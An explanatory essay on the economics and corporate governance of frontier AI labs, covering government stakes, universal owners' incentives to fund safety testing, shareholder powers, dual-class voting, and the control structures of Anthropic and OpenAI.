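The main objection to government stakes in AI firms is that a government that owns the shares has its own reason to protect their price. Trump showed how this might look in an interview. Asked about taking stakes in the labs, he replied "I might" and said the Intel stake had made about $60 billion. He also repeated that regulation could put AI companies out of business (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The government also takes a cut of some of Nvidia's chip sales, so stricter export controls could reduce its revenue. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects from the right that public stakes would concentrate more power in Washington.

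If a safety rule cut Anthropic's value by 5%, a $75 billion government holding would lose $3.75 billion, which is small next to a federal budget of about $7 trillion. The government also has a claim on AI profits already, through the 21% corporate income tax. But a share price is much more visible than a tax receipt, and a president who boasts about a gain will not want to explain a loss. Selling the shares on a fixed timetable would limit this problem. The Treasury had sold all its AIG shares by the end of 2012, at an overall profit of about $23 billion, and all its General Motors shares by the end of 2013, at a loss of about $10 billion.

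### Would aid come with safety conditions?

None of these plans makes aid depend on safety practice. Casar's resolution is about losses and blame, and the proposals for public stakes are about sharing profits. Ramzanali's closest proposal would require cloud companies to know who their customers are, which could help catch people misusing AI, but it would apply to the whole industry and not as a condition of aid. To prevent a crisis, Frazier calls for stricter testing of models before release.

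Conditions on a rescue would not be hard to write. A loan agreement could require a lab to let outside evaluators test its models, report serious incidents and keep a minimum budget for safety work. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, also set conditions, barring recipients from expanding advanced production in China for ten years.

In the Intel deal, by contrast, the government gave up its right to reclaim money or share in profits under an earlier grant when it swapped its remaining grants for shares. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Rescuing an AI lab on those terms would give the public a share of any recovery but almost no say in how the lab tested its models.

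Refusing to rescue a lab also carries a safety risk. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the court's main job is to get creditors as much money as it can, and a failed lab's most valuable assets might include its models. A buyer of those models would not have to keep the lab's safety staff or its rules on release. The US government can block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but it has no general power to block an American buyer for poor safety practices.

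## Do investors have a reason to want safer AI?

A government can attach conditions to a rescue only once a firm is failing. Shareholders could press for safer practices earlier, while it would still help. Whether they have a financial reason to do so depends mainly on what else they own.

### The owner of a single firm

Suppose a founder's entire fortune is a 10% stake in firm X, an AI lab worth $1.5 trillion. X's safety staff want five more weeks to test a new model that is otherwise ready. If X's revenue is growing by 40% a year, the delay would cost up to $50 billion by the formula above.

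Suppose the tests would cut the chance of a disastrous accident from 1% to 0.5%, and that the accident would wipe $20 trillion off the stock market. The expected benefit is $100 billion (0.5% × $20 trillion), twice the cost of the delay. X's shareholders would still be worse off, because limited liability means they can lose only what they invested. If the accident bankrupted X, they would lose $1.5 trillion and other people would bear the rest. The tests are therefore worth only $7.5 billion to them (0.5% × $1.5 trillion). The founder would bear $5 billion of the delay's cost for an expected benefit of $0.75 billion.

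Victims might not collect even the $1.5 trillion. They would have to prove that X caused their losses, and courts rarely compensate investors for a fall in share prices caused by an accident elsewhere. Economists use the term "externalities" for costs that fall on outsiders.

A 2025 proposal on Oxford Law Blogs attributes frontier labs' underinvestment in safety partly to this inability to pay for a catastrophe, and partly to the race between labs and slow regulation. Under the proposal, labs would be jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible firm could pay, just as American insurers already cover some claims on a failed insurer. This would give each lab a reason to watch the others. But in McCluskey's model, all the frontier labs together are worth only $3 trillion, so even joint liability would leave most of a $20 trillion loss unpaid.

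Owners of a single firm do want some safety, because an accident can ruin the firm. X's shareholders would gain from the delay if it cut the chance of ruin by more than 3.3 percentage points (50 ÷ 1,500). Some founders also care about more than money. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown two months before Anthropic's listing. He wanted every lab to slow down, though, and each would lose much less business that way than by stopping alone.

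### The owner of nearly everything

An investor who holds 1% of X and 1% of every other company would lose $0.5 billion from the delay but gain $1 billion in expectation. The delay would therefore leave this investor with an expected net gain of $0.5 billion, even though it would hurt X's founder.

Such an investor is a universal owner, one who holds shares across nearly the whole economy and so loses when one firm harms others. The term dates from the 1990s, when writers on corporate governance applied it to pension funds. Hawley and Williams, in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism*, noted that pension funds and similar institutions had come to own almost half of the shares in American corporations. Their holdings were so broad that they had to consider how one company's actions affected the rest. Hawley (2011), in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics*, extended the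 idea to government investment funds such as Norway's.

In *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2022) reached a similar conclusion from ordinary investment theory. Diversification removes the risks specific to one company, but not systematic risk, which affects the whole market. If Burger King improves its service, it mostly takes customers from McDonald's, and a fund that owns both gains little. Gordon therefore thinks index funds should spend their effort on systematic risks. For example, when an activist investor presses a very large bank to take more risk, an index fund should consider voting with the bank's managers, because the bank's failure could damage all the fund's other holdings.

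The risks Gordon proposed were climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability. An AI accident that disabled banks or power networks would fit his definition too. He does not expect index funds to start campaigns, since their low fees leave little money for campaigning. He expects them mostly to vote on other shareholders' proposals, which he calls "leading from behind".

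Fisch (2020) questioned whether investors would benefit from a safer market, because the market pays them for bearing risk and might pay less if risk fell. But existing shareholders would gain when the risk fell. In the share-price formula above, cutting the return that investors demand from 9% to 8.9%, with growth at 6%, raises the price by 3.4%. Later buyers would earn less and bear less risk. Avoiding an accident also preserves profits, whatever return investors demand.

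### How the answer turns on the probability

The investor gains if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the cut in the chance of an accident, L the loss it would cause across the market, and C the cost of the precaution. The size of the investor's stake cancels out, as long as it is the same in X as in everything else. Here the break-even point is $50 billion ÷ $20 trillion, or 0.25 percentage points.

| Cut in the chance of an accident | Expected gain on a 1% stake | Net of the $0.5 billion cost |
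|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | $0.1 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 0.25 points | $0.5 billion | 0 |
| 0.5 points | $1 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| 1 point | $2 billion | +$1.5 billion |

Nobody can say with any confidence which row is right, because no AI accident on this scale has happened. Expert surveys ask about the total danger, but an investor needs to know how much five weeks of testing at one lab would reduce it. To pay for themselves, the tests must remove at least a fortieth of the danger if the total chance of such an accident is 10%, or a quarter if it is 1%.

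The cost would show up in X's share price within hours, but investors could only guess at the benefit. Pension funds already have this problem with other harms. Sustainable Investor's *A New System for Stewardship* describes funds that accept they are universal owners but cannot estimate how much a harm such as low wages affects their own returns.

### Would rivals fill the gap?

The best-known numerical case for universal ownership is about oil. The law professor Madison Condon supposed that the fund manager BlackRock made ExxonMobil and Chevron cut their emissions by 40%, and that their shares fell by 20%. BlackRock's funds would lose $6.3 billion on the two companies but avoid $9.7 billion of climate damage to their other holdings.

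Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, object that other producers would pump more oil in response to a production cut. BlackRock would lose money if they replaced more than 35% of the cut, and one estimate the paper cites puts the replacement at around 50%. Many of those producers are state-owned companies that universal owners cannot influence.

The break-even point for X's delay is 50%. Whether rivals would offset that much depends on where the danger comes from. If the fault is in X's own model, the tests remove it whatever other labs do. If any model above a certain ability is dangerous, a rival may release one during the five weeks, and the delay would then achieve little. Chinese labs, like foreign oil companies, are mostly outside the reach of American funds.

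Kahan and Rock are more hopeful about steps that competitors can't exploit, such as an oil company installing energy-efficient windows. A lab that spends more on protecting its models from theft is in a similar position, because the spending lowers its profits without delaying a product.

Universal owners also lose less than X does, because some of X's lost customers go to other companies these investors own. If $30 billion of the $50 billion went to those rivals, the market would lose $20 billion and the break-even point would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

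A rule that covered every lab would stop rivals from filling the gap, but it would cost a universal owner far more, because AI-linked firms, worth $37 trillion in McCluskey's model, are now half the market. A slowdown that cut their value by 5% would cost about $1.9 trillion, so to pay for itself it would have to reduce the chance of the $20 trillion accident by more than 9 percentage points. As the market depends more on AI, a universal owner's interests become more like an AI investor's. The cost might be smaller, since most hyperscalers' shares rose when Amodei called for a slowdown.

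### What fund managers earn from safety

Most savers own shares through managers, who have their own incentives. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* that index fund managers spend too little on stewardship, meaning the voting, meetings and pressure investors use to try to influence companies. A manager who charges 0.03% a year and raises the value of clients' holdings by $0.5 billion earns an extra $150,000 a year. Rival funds that track the same index get the same increase without spending anything, so the manager gains no advantage over them.

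Fund managers also have reasons not to annoy companies. They may want a company's business, such as running its retirement plan, and would risk a political backlash if they used their power openly. Their capacity for oversight is also limited. Bebchuk and Hirst found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together vote about 25% of the shares in S&P 500 companies, had only enough stewardship staff to give most of those companies a cursory look.

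These sums are less discouraging for the largest managers. In the example, a manager that votes 8% of every company's shares would add about $4 billion to its clients' holdings and $1.2 million a year to its fees, enough to employ several AI specialists. Kahan and Rock, who are otherwise pessimistic, accept that even a small rise in fees is meaningful at this scale. Bebchuk and Hirst themselves think that index funds oversee companies better than scattered individual shareholders would. But the extra fees in the example come from avoiding an accident, which no manager can demonstrate to clients.

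Fund managers who pick shares have less reason to support a delay at X, because clients compare them with other managers. An accident that takes 28% off every portfolio leaves their ranking unchanged, but a delay hurts any manager who owns more of X than competitors do. Clients also judge managers over short periods. If the half-point cut in risk is spread evenly over ten years, a manager with a three-year horizon counts only $30 billion of the $100 billion benefit, which is less than the $50 billion cost.

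The same company often manages both an index fund and a technology fund, and it has a legal duty to the clients of each. X's delay helps one group of clients and hurts the other. Kahan and Rock therefore expect managers to avoid such trade-offs. In a reply, Gordon (2023) points out that courts already accommodate controlling shareholders, whose interests also differ from those of other owners.

### Softer competition between labs

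Labs race partly because releasing first takes customers from the others. Suppose lab X releases first and $30 billion of value moves to it from its rival Y. X's founder gains, but an investor who owns 1% of both labs gains $300 million on X, loses $300 million on Y, and still bears the risk of a hurried release. Common ownership, in which the same investors own competing firms, could therefore slow a race.

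Common ownership could also raise prices, since investors gain nothing from a price war between companies they own. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported evidence in 2018 that common ownership of US airlines may have raised ticket prices. Azar later attributed the result to owners who were less diversified than universal owners. Bebchuk and Hirst think the general fear about common ownership is unwarranted because index fund managers have so little incentive to intervene in companies. If they are right, those managers are also unlikely to slow a race between AI labs.

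It may be impossible to tell whether investors want to reduce risk or raise prices. Kahan and Rock note that an investor who presses oil companies to pump less to protect the climate also raises the price of oil, and that critics already talk of "climate cartels". Investors who persuaded labs to release models more slowly would face the same suspicion. Gordon answers that a lower risk of economic disaster benefits consumers as well as shareholders. Half the market also consists of companies that buy AI rather than sell it, so universal owners, who hold shares across the whole market, would bear part of any price rise themselves.

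### Gains from replacing workers

Universal owners lose money when a company harms other businesses, but many harms fall on people instead. Kahan and Rock give the examples of pollution that makes people ill and droughts that raise food prices. When AI replaces workers, owners even profit from the harm. If AI moved 1% of US output, roughly $300 billion a year, from wages to profits, and investors valued those profits at 20 times their annual amount, shareholders would gain $6 trillion before tax. An investor who owned 1% of the market would gain $60 billion, compared with the $0.5 billion at stake in X's delay.

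*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) uses a model in which automation moves workers' income to whoever controls the AI systems, according to their wealth when the technology arrived. People who expect this have a reason to build up wealth beforehand, not to slow the technology. Ordinary savers are in a different position, since most depend far more on wages than on shares. Gordon concedes that the people behind a fund have interests apart from their portfolios, and that share ownership is too uneven for a fund's interests to match the public's.

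### Harms that would end markets

An accident that killed everyone would also destroy every portfolio, so universal owners might seem to have the strongest possible reason to prevent it. But market prices carry very little information about such a risk. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the fact that people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. When people save less, interest rates rise. In the standard model, roughly,

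r = ρ + δ + γg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Fast growth, as noted above, raises rates too. With γ at 2, one extra point of extinction risk has the same effect as half a point more growth, and a high rate cannot show which of them investors expect.

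Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, add that money paid out after extinction is worth nothing. A 1% yearly chance of extinction therefore cuts today's value of any payment due in ten years by about 10%, whichever company makes it. If X raised that chance, X's shares would fall no further than those of a supermarket with similar future profits, so a manager judged against the market would see no difference. Anyone who spotted a risk that others had missed could not profit by buying insurance against it, because nobody would be left to collect.

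Andrews and Farboodi also looked at US government bond yields around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected human-level AI sooner. Under the formula above, this could mean that investors expected slower growth or thought extinction less likely. It could also mean that AI was moving wealth to shareholders, who save more, or improving the government's finances. The study is good evidence that bond investors take AI seriously, but it can't show how dangerous they think it is.

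### Shareholders with ethical aims

Shareholders may care about more than the value of their shares. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, argue that managers should pursue what shareholders want, including their ethical aims. A company could maximise profit and leave ethical aims to its shareholders if they could undo its harms by donating their dividends, but not if the harm is inseparable from production. No donation can take back a dangerous model once copies of it are public, so shareholders can prevent that harm only through the company that develops the model.

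Someone with $10,000 in X would lose about $330 from the delay. She might happily accept that loss to make a disaster less likely, and she can consider the lives at risk, which portfolio value leaves out. Hart and Zingales suggest putting such questions to a shareholder vote. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* explains that a vote would do no harm if shareholders cared only about money, because they would reject the proposal.

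Votes weighted by shares would still give wealthy owners most of the say, and savers in default funds usually do not vote, because the fund manager votes for them. Hart and Zingales want managers to follow their investors' preferences, but Bebchuk and Hirst think letting an index fund's investors decide its votes would be counterproductive.

### Which investors and which harms

The financial case for universal owners to want safer AI is strongest for accidents that would damage many other companies while leaving markets open.

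| Harm | Who bears it | Universal owner's financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on banks or power networks | Many listed companies | Prevention, if it cuts the risk enough |
| Accident that leads to an emergency ban | AI firms, then the wider market | Prevention, if it cuts the risk enough |
| Loss of privacy or harm to users' health | Mostly individuals | Weak, beyond the cost of lawsuits |
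| Lost jobs | Workers | Often against prevention |
| Human extinction | Everyone | Prevention, but market prices give no guidance |

Pension funds that must pay benefits for decades, and government investment funds like Norway's, have the clearest reason to push for safer AI. They own their assets instead of earning a small fee on them, though their staff also have careers and targets to think about. Index fund managers have a weaker version of the same reason, and managers who compete on yearly returns have almost none. Founders and early investors with large stakes in a single lab mostly have opposing financial interests. Enriques and Romano, in *Rewiring Corporate Law*, would accept this division for most companies but give diversified shareholders more weight at the few central firms whose failures could be catastrophic.

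For now, universal owners have the least at stake in the labs. OpenAI is not listed, and Institutional Investor's *AI Diligence Question Every Asset Owner Should Be Asking* reports that investors in private labs learn only what their fund managers choose to tell them, and almost nobody asks about safety. An investor with 1% of the shares Anthropic sold in its listing owns only about 0.05% of the company. A delay that cost Anthropic $50 billion would cost that investor about $27 million directly, against an expected gain of $1 billion on the rest of the market. However, such a small stake carries very few votes.

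## What powers do shareholders have over AI firms?

Even an investor who owned 10% of Anthropic's ordinary shares could not decide anything at the company. How much influence shareholders' legal powers give them depends on the company's charter, which sets out who may vote on what, and on whether the company still needs investors' money.

| Power | Does it bind the company? | Does it work if the firm needs no new money? |
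|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | Yes | Yes, if outsiders hold enough votes |
| Shareholder proposals | Usually not | Yes, as pressure |
| Private meetings | No | Yes, as pressure |
| Inspecting records | Yes, through a court | Yes |
| Suing directors | Yes, if the suit succeeds | Yes |
| Selling shares | No | Only through the share price |
| Refusing new money | In effect, yes | No |

### Electing directors

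The board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and can overrule management on any decision, including the release of a model. Shareholders of most large US companies elect the whole board every year, but usually nobody stands against the board's own candidates. A director whom most voters reject normally has to offer to resign, but the other directors can refuse.

Contested board elections are rarer, but their results are binding. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, nominated four board candidates it thought would better prepare the company for a low-carbon economy. Three won, with support from BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. A fund worried about AI safety could try the same at Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, where every share has one vote. It would need the support of the same three managers, which seldom vote against a board.

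Directors at such companies have real power over a founder. Jensen Huang owns less than 4% of Nvidia, and in November 2026 he was out as chief executive until the board reinstated him.

### Proposals and private meetings

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting. For meetings in 2026, the proposer had to have owned at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Under those rules, someone who first bought Anthropic shares at its listing cannot submit a proposal before November 2027.

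Most shareholder proposals are advisory, so a board may ignore one that wins 90% of the votes. Boards often act on majority votes anyway, because directors who don't may lose support at the next election. Shareholders can also make binding changes to a company's bylaws, but Delaware courts limit these changes to procedure, so they can't dictate business decisions. A bylaw might require directors to hear from the safety staff before a release, but it could not forbid the release.

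Companies can leave out shareholder proposals that concern their ordinary business or that won too few votes in earlier years. In November 2025 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stopped reviewing most of these decisions for the coming annual meeting season. Shareholders who thought a company had wrongly left out a proposal then had little choice but to sue.

Large investors also meet executives in private, where they can ask detailed questions. A company generally may not give them information that would move its share price unless it makes the information public or the investors agree to keep it secret. SEC guidance issued in February 2025 has made it riskier for a holder of more than 5% of a company's shares to pressure the company. A holder that threatens to vote against directors unless the company changes a policy may have to disclose more about its stake,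 and sooner. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies after the guidance came out.

### Records and lawsuits

Shareholders of a Delaware company can demand to see its records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and some evidence for the suspicion. A court can enforce the demand. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right mostly to formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers that directors received. These documents would show whether a board had discussed a dangerous test result, but would not usually include engineers' messages about it.

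Suing directors is harder, because courts rarely second-guess a business decision made honestly and with reasonable information. The most important exception for safety is when a board made no real effort to monitor a serious danger. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company.

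By that standard, a lab's directors would risk liability if they never asked about model testing, but probably not if they received a report on the risks, discussed it and released the model anyway.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. SoftwareSeni's *Can AI governance survive the public markets* reports that shareholders can sue a board for failing to strike this balance if they own 2% of the stock or $2 million worth. For a listed company, the lower of the two applies. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million buys about 24,000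 shares, so a modest pension fund could bring such a case.

This right to sue is one of the few powers that investors who want more safety have at Anthropic but would not have at Microsoft. It is weak because the law accepts any balance of interests that informed and disinterested directors choose, unless no sensible person would approve it. Only shareholders can bring this suit, so people harmed by a model cannot. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the corporate form makes it legal for directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. A company can also give up the status. Delaware requires only a majority vote of shareholders unless the charter sets a higher bar, and xAI, which had a similar status in Nevada, dropped it in 2024.

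### Selling, and refusing new money

A shareholder who sells passes the share to another investor, often one who cares less about safety, and the company loses no cash. Heavy selling can still hurt the company by lowering its share price, which reduces the money it can raise from new shares and the value of employees' share-based pay. Finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in 2021 that ethical investors' refusal to hold certain shares had changed those companies' cost of capital too little to affect how the companies behaved. They advised such investors to keep their shares and vote, which is good advice only where those votes can influence decisions. Index funds cannot sell a company's shares while it remains in the index.

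Refusing to supply new money is a much stronger power, as long as the company needs the money. OpenAI still spends more than it earns, so its investors can set terms. The hyperscalers could do without new money if they built more slowly.

Investors gave up their strongest power over Anthropic, the ability to withhold money it needed, when they bought its shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before its listing. It also explains that Anthropic's huge loss in the first half of 2026 came from revaluing notes that had in effect already become shares. Its cash flow was positive. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. Together, these sums are $248 billion, three and a half times the $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year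 after 30 September. Investors could regain their power if revenue disappointed, because the company's longer-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion.

### The arithmetic of extra votes

Dual-class shares give founders or other insiders more votes per share than everybody else. If insiders' shares have k votes each and all other shares have one, insiders hold half the votes once they own this fraction of the company:

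1 / (k + 1)

With ten votes per share, that is one eleventh, or about 9%.

Meta has about 2.2 billion Class A shares with one vote each, and about 340 million Class B shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares. Class B shares make up 13% of Meta's shares but carry 61% of the votes.

Suppose a shareholder proposes that Meta publish the results of its safety tests, Zuckerberg votes against it, and 70% of the Class A votes are in favour. The proposal gets 1.54 billion votes, or 27.5%, and fails. Even if every outside shareholder supported it, it would fail with 39%. Dividing the reported result by outside shareholders' share of the votes gives their level of support (27.5 ÷ 39.3 = 70%). This calculation assumes that everybody votes. Many small holders don't, so reported results tend to understate outside support even more.

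The same arithmetic can let a company keep a proposal off the ballot even if most outside shareholders support it. Under the rules for 2026 meetings, a company could refuse a proposal for up to three years if shareholders had voted on the subject at least three times in five years and the latest vote was below 25%. At Meta, a proposal needs 64% of outside votes to reach 25% of the total. If 60% of outside votes backed a proposal every year, Meta could refuse it after the third vote.

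Dual-class listings have become common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Large investors have opposed the practice for years, and from 2017 to 2023 S&P Dow Jones Indices kept new dual-class companies out of the S&P 500. But Ritter found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4. This doesn't show that founder control improves companies, because founders of the most promising ones can demand it and still find buyers.

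### Who controls each firm

The figures for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are approximate and come from their annual proxy statements, which companies send out before a shareholder vote.

| Firm | Who holds the votes | Who elects the board | What outside shareholders can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about 52% | The two founders, in effect | Nothing that both founders oppose |
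| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | Zuckerberg, in effect | Nothing that he opposes |
| Microsoft | Widely spread | All shareholders | Board elections and mergers |
| Amazon | Widely spread; Jeff Bezos has about a tenth | All shareholders | Board elections and mergers |
| Nvidia | Widely spread; Huang has under 4% | All shareholders | Board elections and mergers |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Elon Musk, about 79% before the xAI merger | Musk, in effect | Nothing that he opposes |
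| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, for the board | The foundation | Nothing about who sits on the board |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, 50.1% of general votes | A trust elects four directors, the general vote three | Nothing, unless the founders are deadlocked |

SpaceX's shareholders may have less recourse than those of the other firms, even apart from voting rights. The company is incorporated in Texas, which since 2025 has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the stock, for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. Texas also lets listed companies headquartered there require shareholders to own $1 million or 3% of the stock before submitting a proposal.

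### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic has five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
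| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, so the seven together own about 9% of the company. Those shares add about seven points or more to their 50.1%. Unlike Zuckerberg's majority, theirs doesn't depend on owning a particular amount of stock. Founders could give away 98% of their stock without losing the majority. Issuing new shares doesn't dilute it either (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Any four of the seven decide how to cast the founders' vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

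Public shareholders can vote on three directors and on whatever else comes before a general meeting. In the October filing, Anthropic warned that they generally cannot affect any result "regardless of how they vote". The exception is when a majority of the founders can't agree. The founders' share then votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so the public's votes decide the matter. The founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. Class A holders would then control the general vote, but the trust would still elect the board's majority.

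Outside investors had more say before Anthropic's listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the arrangements in early October, lists a director, Yasmin Razavi, elected by investors with voting preferred shares. The general vote now fills all three seats that the trust does not. Investors had a say in the change, because Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' special share (The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*).

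The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep Anthropic to its public purpose, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. In October they were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth place was vacant. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of the board, and they can renew their one-year terms without limit. According to Zinner, one of the four directors they elect needs an additional approval, so the trust alone can fill only three of the seven board seats.

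The trust influences the company by choosing directors, who could dismiss a chief executive, but it does not run the company or approve releases. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that requires management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. None of the trustees made a career in AI, which supports his view.

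Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to restrain shareholders, but the company originally gave them a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's outside lawyers described this failsafe in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the details were secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

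Part of the objection no longer applies because the October filing made the trust agreement public, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Mowshowitz reads that filing as now allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them, so the power to override it seems to have moved from outside investors towards insiders. Employees may care more about safety than investors do, but many of them also own a lot of Anthropic stock, and they lose their special votes if they leave for a competitor.

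Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the November sales and Google owned 13.4%, before counting extra shares that the underwriters could buy. Rijo had reported that Amazon's agreement capped its stake at 12%, so the cap must have changed or must count the holding differently. Together, the two companies are entitled to 28% of any profits, but they have no general votes and cannot elect a director. If they sold their shares to unrelated buyers, the shares would convert to Class A and carry votes, but the founders could still outvote the new holders.

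Any influence they exert comes through contracts. Google agreed to provide more financing if Anthropic meets conditions that include revenue targets, and both companies supply Anthropic's computing. A supplier that releases money when revenue rises gives a lab a reason to sell more and sell sooner. Zinner notes that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has pressed Anthropic to do anything.

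### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and the OpenAI Foundation still controls it. Its business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The foundation holds 26% of the shares, according to Stokel-Walker. Microsoft held about 27% after the restructuring, and employees and other investors owned the rest. Sales of new shares change these percentages but not the foundation's right to appoint and remove every director.

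Microsoft has no seat on OpenAI's board. As at Anthropic, its main rights are contractual, including the use of OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The other investors can influence OpenAI mostly by refusing to put in more money.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. This duty is stricter than that of Anthropic's directors, who balance the two. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. By default, though, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release a model.

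Many people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's, which makes it harder for one board to check the other. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's meetings without a vote.

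OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but that was not enough to make the decision last once employees and investors objected. The episode doesn't show that investors would defeat a board acting on safety grounds, because an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust and not a dispute about safety.

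An OpenAI stock market listing could put pressure on the foundation's powers, though Altman does not expect one before 2027. Fortune quoted a warning that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure lowered the price investors would pay.

### Does shutting investors out make AI safer?

Anthropic and OpenAI limit investors' power so that investors cannot push the companies to put profit ahead of safety. These limits also prevent investors from pushing the companies to be more careful.

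The case for accepting this is that a precaution such as lab X's five-week delay can benefit the whole market and still leave investors who own only that lab's shares worse off. If Anthropic had one class of shares, such investors could replace the directors who ordered a delay, or sell to a buyer who would. Founders insulated from shareholder votes can accept the loss. Diversified investors would favour the delay, but the fund managers who vote on their behalf seldom start campaigns. If these are the only investors available, little is lost by denying them control.

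Investors also bought shares in Anthropic's offering even though they could read in the terms that their votes would have almost no influence.

The main argument against this arrangement is that it replaces many people's judgement with that of a few. Frazier calls choosing five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders also own large stakes in a single lab, and such owners have the weakest financial reason to want costly precautions. At the listing price, each founder had about $20 billion of shares. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would reduce the conflict but leave each with about $4 billion.

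Bodies set up to protect a company's mission can also fail for reasons unrelated to votes. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the ice cream maker kept an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2021 that board backed an end to sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, but the next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there. Unilever could do this despite the board's formal veto because it controlled the assets. Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position because it elects directors of the company that owns the models, though the trust's survival may depend on founders and employees.

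A charter could separate the two kinds of investor influence, for example by giving outside shareholders a separate vote on whether to commission an independent safety audit but no vote on the pace of releases. Delaware law gives companies wide freedom to write such provisions. Investors and founders may still disagree about what is safer. A founder could honestly believe that a shareholder-led pause at one careful lab would let a careless one take the lead. An audit avoids most of that problem because it takes little time and leaves the decision with the board.

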